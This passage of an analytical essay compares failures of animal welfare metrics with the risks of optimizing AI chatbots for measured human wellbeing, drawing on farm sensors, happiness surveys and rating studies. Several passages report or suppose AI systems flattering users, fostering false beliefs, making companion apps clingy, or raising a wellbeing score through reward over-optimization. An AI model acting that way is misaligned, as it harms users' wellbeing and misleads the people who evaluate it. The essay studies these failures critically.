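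Acting on the sign alone leads to **causal** failure. A controller that had to keep a barn's respiratory score high could add a cough suppressant to the water, which would improve the score without changing the pigs' lungs. *AI-Based Respiratory Monitoring-Guided Evaluation of Rottlerin Therapy for PRRS* (2026) avoids this mistake. It used SoundTalks on pig farms to detect worsening disease and support clinical decisions, but not as a direct measure of whether the treatment worked.

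Automation also makes **extremal** failure more likely, because a controller that tries out different light, heat and feed settings will favour whichever ones score highest, including settings where the model overrates welfare. Without a controller, a model that performs badly on an unfamiliar farm just gives inaccurate scores, which the farmer may notice. A controller might dim the lights in a hen house until the camera no longer detects pecking. This is a prediction, as is Tuyttens and colleagues' related concern that farmers will keep pens bare because cameras track animals more easily against a plain background.

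**Regressional** error becomes harder to average out when two hundred barns use the same model, because they all share its flaws, whereas two hundred inspectors would each misjudge cows differently. Some sensor error still varies between devices. *Validation and interdevice reliability of a behavior monitoring collar* (Lovatti, Dijkinga and colleagues, 2024) found low reliability between collars of the same type. One update can fix a shared flaw in every barn, provided someone still examines enough cows to discover it.

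**Adversarial** failure depends on who gets paid for good scores. Stygar and colleagues discuss using sensors for welfare labels and support payments, which would give farmers a reason to keep lame cows away from the camera. A missing cow would at least be easier to notice in continuous records than at a yearly audit.

### When welfare and profit diverge

Farmers mostly buy systems that raise output or save labour. Tuyttens and colleagues cite a survey of Italian farms in which 48.6% used automatic oestrus detection, which tells a farmer when to inseminate a cow, but only 0.2% used automatic lameness monitoring. *Animal Welfare Management in a Digital World* (Buller, Blokhuis and colleagues, 2020) warns that health and productivity could come to define welfare if the technology continues to focus on them. Ease of use can also narrow what is measured. When Day and colleagues used an algorithm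 to choose welfare indicators for broilers, it removed those that were moderately difficult to use.

Welfare and profit often coincide. Hudson and colleagues estimate that a case of lameness costs roughly $120 to $300, and say this is probably an underestimate because the figures are old. A farmer therefore has a financial reason to treat lame cows early. But if a cow gives little milk, slaughtering her may be more profitable than treating her. However accurate the camera is, the same alert could lead to treatment or slaughter, depending on what the farmer or the software is maximizing.

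SmartGuard creates a similar conflict between the interests of two animals. The farmer loses money when a piglet dies but may lose nothing when a sow is frightened, and the count of piglets saved doesn't include her fear. As with delousing salmon, the harm would be a side effect even if the software identified every squeal correctly.

### What an animal-aligned AI should pursue

People who want AI systems to serve animals' interests have to decide what the systems should aim for. Anima International, an animal advocacy organisation, discusses this in a newsletter about aligning AI with animal welfare. The newsletter is mainly about future superintelligent systems, but people who design barn controllers also have to choose a target.

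The possible targets range from broad values, such as compassion and fairness, to specific outcomes, such as replacing all animal farming with cultivated meat. The newsletter's author is less confident about more specific targets, and is 98% confident that AI should treat animals as sentient, 85% that it should work to reduce suffering and increase happiness, and 70% that it should work to abolish slaughter for food, clothing and research.

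The newsletter therefore proposes looking for *minimum viable values*, the smallest set that would reliably lead an AI to create a good future for animals. Extending compassion and fairness to every being that can suffer might be enough. More capable systems could then work out harder questions, such as how to compare a pig's suffering with a shrimp's.

One of the newsletter's examples shows the danger of making a target too specific. The target treats one minute of excruciating pain as equal to 100 hours of annoying pain, a ratio of 6,000 to 1. If the true ratio were 600 to 1, a system using this target would accept up to ten times too much mild pain to prevent severe pain. SmartGuard could then raise its welfare score by causing a sow days of annoying pain to spare a piglet one minute of excruciating pain.

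Giving an AI system broad values avoids committing it to a wrong number, but makes it harder to check whether the system follows them. The newsletter suggests training AI on practical cases where people can agree. For instance, a purchasing agent should choose higher-welfare eggs if the extra cost is reasonable. This training could work well for similar decisions, but nobody knows whether the system would apply the lesson sensibly to very different ones, such as whether to use genetic technology to end predation. Anima International calls for research on this question.

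A model's statements about animals are also a poor guide to its decisions. The author's team found that most current AI models call animal welfare important when asked. The models differed most in whether they still gave it weight when it conflicted with other goals or the user objected. A test of farm software should therefore include decisions where welfare costs money, such as whether to treat a lame cow that would recover but is worth more at slaughter.

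## Where the comparison between animals and people breaks down

Someone who uses a chatbot can rate it, complain about it and delete it, whereas a cow with sore feet cannot say how much they hurt, dispute her lameness score or move to another farm. People may also need more from life than comfort, and unlike farm animals, they are not bred to suit a product.

A difference between animals and people matters to the analogy only if it affects why a proxy fails. Some differences protect people, while others expose them to failures that animals never face. In some cases, the harm is not a proxy failure.

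### People can say how they are

Unlike hens, people can easily answer questions such as how they would rate their lives from 0 to 10. Their answers can reveal things that no inspector could see, such as regret about an evening spent with a companion app. But the scale has no units, and according to *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025), sceptics doubt whether "6 out of 10" means the same for two people, or for one person a year apart.

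In many rich countries, average life satisfaction has barely changed over decades of economic growth. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) discusses two explanations. One is the *hedonic treadmill*, in which people get used to better lives and feel no happier than before. The other is *rescaling*, in which people feel happier but rate their lives more strictly, because the best life they can imagine has improved too. Both produce the same flat average ratings.

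Health researchers face a similar problem when patients' standards change during an illness, a change they call *response shift*. One way they check for it is the *then-test*, in which patients rate their earlier health again by their present standards. Prati and Senik apply the same idea to life satisfaction.

Suppose a woman rated her life 7 in 2018 and rates it 7 again in 2023, but now says that her life in 2018 was a 9. If she remembers correctly, she now calls 9 what she used to call 7, so her present 7 would be less than 7 on her old scale. If her new scale multiplies every old rating by 9/7, her present 7 equals 7 × 7/9, or about 5.4, on the old scale. If it instead adds two points to every old rating, her present 7 equals 5.

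Ukrainians reported the same average life satisfaction in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018, but after correction for a shrinking scale, it had fallen by almost two steps. Americans' average reports stayed flat between 1959 and 2008, but after the correction, they rose to between two and two and a half times the starting level.

These corrections rely on memory. Prati and Senik (2022) found that happy people remember their lives as having improved more than they did, while unhappy people exaggerate how much theirs have got worse. Ukrainians made unhappy by the war may therefore remember 2018 as better than it was. The newer method allows for an average memory error, but it cannot establish that people are rescaling their answers rather than getting used to their circumstances.

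A tutoring chatbot could raise a student's rating of its help by persuading her that mediocre help is normal. To check for this, the developer could ask her to rate last term's help again by her current standards. If she rates it higher than she did at the time, the increase probably reflects lower standards rather than better help. Lower expectations can't reduce a hen's wound count, though a farm's records can mislead in many other ways.

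People also differ in how they use a scale. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) asked about 3,350 online workers *calibration questions*, which should have the same answer for everyone, such as how dark a circle is on a scale from 0 to 100. Some people gave higher numbers throughout, and some used a wider range of the scale than others. A person who avoids extremes might answer 26 where the average respondent answers 20, and 74 where they answer 80.

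When Benjamin and colleagues corrected for these habits and for random response error, the variance of wellbeing ratings between people fell by more than half. But the correction hardly changed how life satisfaction related to demographic characteristics. Kaiser (2026) points out in comments on the paper that the correction also assumes everyone perceives the calibration items the same way.

A developer that randomly assigns people to two chatbots can mostly ignore differences in how generously people rate, because generous raters will be about equally common in both groups. Random assignment doesn't help if one of the chatbots changes how people use the rating scale.

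Finally, people may know how they feel and report something else. In *Do People Report Happiness Accurately?*, Andreoni, Bernheim and Jia (2024) asked people to imagine that their relationship had ended. Participants estimated how happy they would feel two months later and how happy they would *say* they were in a survey. On a seven-point scale, they expected to overstate their happiness by 0.57 points on average. The figure was 0.49 for the death of a loved one, but close to zero for a promotion or a dream job.

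To check the method, Andreoni and colleagues had one group flip a coin ten times and paid them 10 cents for each head they reported. This group exaggerated by 0.59 heads on average. A second group, asked only what they would report, expected to exaggerate by 0.57 heads. The result suggests that people can predict their own dishonesty, although lying about coins for money is not much like telling a survey that you're fine.

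If what has happened to people affects how accurately they report their happiness, a survey could hide a harm. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic answers made people less willing to repair a relationship. Nobody has shown that such answers lead to breakups, but if they did, a happiness survey would probably understate the harm.

The failures of animal welfare metrics are a weaker warning when a developer uses people's reports of their own wellbeing to find problems. When a developer trains a system to raise the wellbeing people report, the warning is of a different kind, because the system can do so by changing how strictly or honestly people answer.

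### People can work out what someone is measuring

On farms, only the people in charge can game a welfare score. A pig can learn that pressing a lever brings food, but it doesn't know that an auditor will count its wounds. When a measure of wellbeing is based on people's own behaviour, the people being measured can game it too.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people change their behavior to influence what an algorithm recommends, using 750 participants and a custom music player. They told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and randomly assigned each participant one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned people's tastes. Those who read that it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who read that it mainly used listening time. People who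 expected recommendations also behaved differently from those who didn't.

Nearly half the participants said they did similar things on real platforms. Some ignore content they like so the platform won't show them too much of it, and some keep separate accounts for different moods.

Cen and colleagues model a naive user as one who responds to each song in whatever way is best at that moment. A strategic user maximizes the total

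U(B₁, Z₁) + U(B₂, Z₂) + … + U(B_T, Z_T),

where Z is the song at each step, B is the user's response and U is how much the user gets out of it. The strategic user knows that today's response affects tomorrow's songs. Playing a guilty pleasure might be worth 3 more than skipping it. If playing it would fill the next ten slots with songs worth 1 instead of 2, the user would lose 10 later and should skip it.

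These users mostly want to help the algorithm serve them, so they are hardly adversaries. But a skip no longer shows that someone dislikes a song, and after a company changes its algorithm, its old data may no longer predict what people will do.

People also adjust their answers to protect someone else. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) studied an online labour market where employers rate the workers they hire. The share of workers who received five stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Filippas and colleagues attribute more than half of the rise in scores to lower standards, partly because employers later gave more stars with the same written comments.

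For ten months, the platform also collected private ratings that neither the workers nor other employers saw. Among employers who privately said they would definitely not hire a worker again, 28.4% publicly gave that worker four stars or more. When the platform began showing other employers the averages of the private ratings, those ratings immediately started to rise, although the tone of the written comments hardly changed. Workers usually couldn't tell who had given which rating, so fear of retaliation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Employers probably also didn't want to damage someone's livelihood.

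Users might be similarly lenient with a companion chatbot that seems hurt by criticism. This is a prediction, but Filippas and colleagues expect ratings to inflate more when interactions are personal.

Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, expect citizens to answer strategically too once a government adopts a national happiness index as its goal. But one answer barely moves a national average, so most people probably have little motive to do this. The motive should be stronger when a rating changes the rater's own feed or affects someone they have just worked with.

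Strategic answers strengthen the warning because they are another way for a proxy to diverge from the goal. Unlike pigs, people can also use their answers to gain some influence over a system that evaluates them.

### When nobody was aiming at wellbeing

Most farmers aim to profit from selling meat, milk or eggs, and treat measured welfare as a standard they have to meet. Farms below the standard have a strong incentive to find the cheapest way to meet it, but farms above it have little reason to go further. A slaughter plant that can have at most 3% of its cattle vocalize gains nothing in the audit by going from 2% to 1%.

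If a developer instead trains an AI system to maximize a wellbeing score, there is no threshold c at which the pressure to raise the score M stops. Training continues to reward increases in M even after the system has run out of ways to raise it by improving wellbeing. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this kind of continued pressure turned gains into losses. Making wellbeing the objective thus strengthens the warning from animal welfare metrics, even though the developer's intentions are better than the farmer's. The developer could reduce the pressure by requiring only a minimum score, but would then need to choose something else for the system to maximize.

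Many commercial AI products probably have more in common with the farm. Suppose a companion app earns $10 a month from each user with a calm version and $12 with a clingy one, but a perfectly accurate measure of benefit to the user scores the calm version 5 and the clingy version 1. A company that chose the clingy version because it took engagement as a sign of benefit would change its mind if it saw these scores. A company that only wanted revenue would keep the clingy version, because it was using engagement as a proxy for revenue and the proxy was accurate.

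Kleinberg and colleagues' model assumes a company that wants its users to be happy. A greedy company may look the same from the outside until someone shows it evidence of harm. OpenAI quickly withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update, which suggests the company had made a mistake, but a company that cared only about its reputation might have done the same.

The animal cases are ambiguous in the same way. Broiler breeders wanted meat and got it, so growth failed as a proxy only for people who took it as a sign that the birds were doing well.

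If a company knowingly accepts harm for profit, the warning is different, because a better measure won't help unless the company has a reason to act on it. A regulator could give it one by charging it for lost benefit. In the example, each user loses 4 units of benefit with the clingy version, so any charge above 50 cents a unit would make the calm version more profitable. But the regulator would have to estimate the benefit, and the company would then profit from inflating the estimate, so the charge would create a proxy problem that hadn't existed before.

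### What a good life consists of

Philosophers usually divide theories of wellbeing into three groups. According to *hedonism*, a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and little suffering. According to *desire theories*, it goes well to the extent that people get what they want, or would want if well informed. According to *objective-list theories*, some things, such as knowledge, friendship or autonomy, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

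These theories can disagree about the same product:

| What the chatbot does | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a comforting lie that the user never discovers | Better off | Worse off if the user wanted the truth | Loses knowledge |
| Makes all of a contented user's decisions | Better off if life feels better | Depends on whether the user wants to decide | Loses autonomy |
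| Sets hard exercises that a student hates but wants to master | Worse off unless later enjoyment makes up for it | Better off | Gains knowledge |

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people say they wouldn't plug in for life, which suggests they want to do things and not just feel as if they were doing them. But some of this reluctance may come from attachment to the life they already have, so the thought experiment doesn't refute hedonism.

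People's choices also suggest that they want more than happiness. Prati and Senik cite a study in which the aim of maximizing happiness explained only 80% of choices. The rest could be mistakes, but could also reflect other things people value.

People and animals seem to differ most in how much deception matters to their welfare. Some owners give a horse that lives alone a mirror for company. If the mirror calms the horse, few people would complain that the owner has deceived it. But a widower who talks every evening to a chatbot that claims to love him might feel cheated if he came to believe that it had no feelings. An objective-list theorist could say that he lacks something important even if he never wonders about it.

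The difference is smaller for autonomy. Some animal welfare scientists, such as Marek Špinka, value animals' agency, their capacity to act on their surroundings, solve problems and gain skills. Many animals will work for food even when the same food is freely available. A hedonist can reply that the work is enjoyable or teaches the animal something useful, so this behaviour doesn't show that agency is good in itself. But animals in a barn that provides everything and leaves them nothing to do could still have poor lives, as could people whose every decision is made by a chatbot.

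On a hedonist view, the warning from animal welfare metrics applies to people with little change. Satisfaction reports would fail for the same kinds of reasons as stress hormone measurements. Other theories of wellbeing strengthen the warning because they include things that satisfaction reports can miss entirely. For example, Claude got high ratings from users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs. A hedonist would count this as a failure only if the beliefs later make someone unhappy, but anyone who thinks knowing the truth is part of wellbeing should count a false belief as a loss immediately.

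A developer who accepts an objective list would have to test what users know and can do for themselves, as well as how they feel. But the developer would also have to decide what belongs on the list, and users may disagree. Someone who is happy to let a chatbot plan every meal may not want a system that pushes him to become more autonomous.

### Leaving, complaining and voting

A hen in a battery cage has to rely on people to get her out. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond when an organisation serves them badly. They can leave, which he called *exit*, or complain, which he called *voice*.

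Users who foresee a bad session can stay away, as they do in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, and this limits how bad a product can get. A battery hen lacks this protection because it can't leave its cage.

Being able to leave protects users less when leaving is painful. Suppose that quitting a companion app would hurt a user by 10 points, because she would lose years of conversations and miss the companion. She would then stay until the app was 10 points worse for her than no app at all. A company that makes leaving more painful can therefore keep its users with a worse product.

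The people who most need to stop using an AI system may also find it hardest to stop, like those Zhao and colleagues had to exclude because they wouldn't give up AI. Others have little choice, such as an employee whose firm requires a particular assistant or a pupil whose school has bought only one tutoring system.

People who complain can explain what went wrong, while those who just delete an app usually don't say why. Someone who sues may also be able to make the company hand over records that no outsider has seen. But people have to notice a harm before they leave, complain or sue over it, and a user who has come to believe something false has no obvious reason to complain.

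Voters can also restrain a government that misuses a wellbeing score. *Political economy of happiness* (2022) argues that citizens need competition between parties to benefit from happiness research. An opposition party has a reason to question figures that flatter the government. Animals cannot vote, so they depend on voters who care about them, and those voters may care more about the price of chicken than about animal welfare.

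People's ability to leave and complain probably weakens the warning from animal welfare more than any other difference does, at least for an adult who can see that a product is harming them and has a good alternative. It weakens the warning much less for a child or for anyone who depends on a companion chatbot.

### Herds and individuals

Breeders change animals over generations, and farmers tend to house and feed a whole flock the same way, but a chatbot can adapt to one person within a single conversation.

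AI models can be changed much faster than animal breeds, so mistakes can spread faster but are also easier to reverse. An AI company can send a faulty update to millions of people before anyone has studied its effects. But it can also restore the previous model within days, whereas a breeder with lame birds may need years to undo the damage. Restoring the model still doesn't undo what people did because of the faulty version, such as sending a furious letter.

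Personalization makes harm harder to find, as with the susceptible minority in Williams and colleagues' experiments. If an update leaves 98 of 100 users 1 point better off and the other two 20 points worse off, the average still rises by 0.58 points. An inspector in a barn can see the worst-off birds among the others, but nobody can watch a hundred private conversations side by side.

Adapting to one person also brings back an error that large trials remove. Suppose a chatbot tries 20 styles of reply on one user and keeps the one she rates highest. The styles' true values to her follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Because her mood varies, each rating adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 2. The highest rating will be about 4.2 points above average, but the style that earned it will be only about 0.8 points above average in true value. The best style for her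 would have been about 1.9 points above average.

A company that tested each style on thousands of people would average out most of this error, but it would find the best style for people in general rather than for her. It could start from the general result and adapt to a user only when many of that user's ratings are consistent.

Personalization can help people. A barn has one temperature for all its pigs, while a chatbot could explain a diagnosis differently to a frightened patient and a curious one. Farm technology is also becoming more individual, as with the strap that shocks a single sow. But when a system optimizes a bad proxy for wellbeing, personalization strengthens the warning from animal welfare, because the system can find whatever raises each person's score.

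### Checking a measure without seeing the goal

In one respect the comparison holds up better than it first appears, because nobody can directly observe how an animal or another person feels. Andreoni and colleagues point out that there is no setting in which researchers know people's true happiness and can compare it with their answers. They write the reported happiness in situation *x* as

r(x) = h(x) + b,

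where *h* is true happiness and *b* is the reporting bias. Even if *r* and *h* correlate strongly, *b* may depend on *x*, and a survey could then rank two situations in the wrong order.

Browning (2023), in *Validating Indicators of Subjective Animal Welfare*, calls a quantity like this a *hidden target*. Ecologists can at least sometimes check a cheap indicator of biodiversity against a more thorough survey, but welfare scientists have nothing equivalent for feelings. Browning's solution uses two kinds of indicator. *Causal indicators* are conditions that change welfare, such as food and company, and *effect indicators* are results of it, such as cries and heart rate. She proposes four steps:

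1. Start with a plausible assumption about one kind of indicator, for example that goats feel worse when they can see food but can't reach it.
2. Change the food supply and see whether an indicator of the other kind, such as the position of the goats' ears, changes with it.
3. Repeat the test with a different assumption, for example that goats feel worse when they are alone.
4. Use the indicators that pass to test others.

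Browning illustrates the method with an experiment on goats that used both food and company. If the same sign appears when goats are frustrated over food and when they are isolated, bad feeling is a likely explanation, because the two situations otherwise have little in common. But both might also agitate a goat, so researchers also need to test goats that are pleasantly excited. Otherwise they may validate a sign as a measure of distress when it only measures arousal.

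The third step matters because no single starting assumption is certain. Suppose three tests each have a one in five chance of giving a misleading result. If they go wrong for unrelated reasons, all three will mislead only once in 125 times. An argument that depends on three steps in a row, each with the same chance of being wrong, holds only 51% of the time. As with combined welfare measures, the benefit of using several tests disappears if they share a mistaken assumption.

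Human research can supply some of the starting assumptions. Browning describes a proposal by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp to give animals drugs that people report make them happier or sadder, and see how the animals' play or calls change. This is similar to Mason's drug test but uses human reports as evidence of what the drug does, so it also relies on people describing the effects accurately enough. Andreoni and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, but people who don't know which drug they have taken should have less reason to appear happier than they are than people who have just lost a partner.

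Researchers can also test corrections to human reports against something outside the survey. Benjamin and colleagues asked people to rate their own height from 0 to 100, and found that correcting for how people used the scale brought the ratings closer to the heights they gave in ordinary units. Prati and Senik found that events such as marriage and unemployment explained 1.5 to 2 times as much of the variation in their corrected measure as in ordinary life satisfaction. Their correction also changed the association between having a child and life satisfaction from negative to positive. That might mean the correction works, or that parents remember life before the child as worse than it was.

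Wellbeing is hard to measure in both animals and people, so the warning from animal welfare still applies, although there are more ways to check a measure in people. An AI developer could use Browning's method to test a wellbeing survey before using it to compare chatbots. The developer might randomly assign some people to get help seeing their friends more often and others to get help sleeping better, then check that both groups' answers improve. Neither test would show how a chatbot's flattery affects the answers, so the developer should repeat the experiment with people who have used the chatbot for months. If better sleep no longer changes their answers, the survey may have stopped measuring what it measured before.
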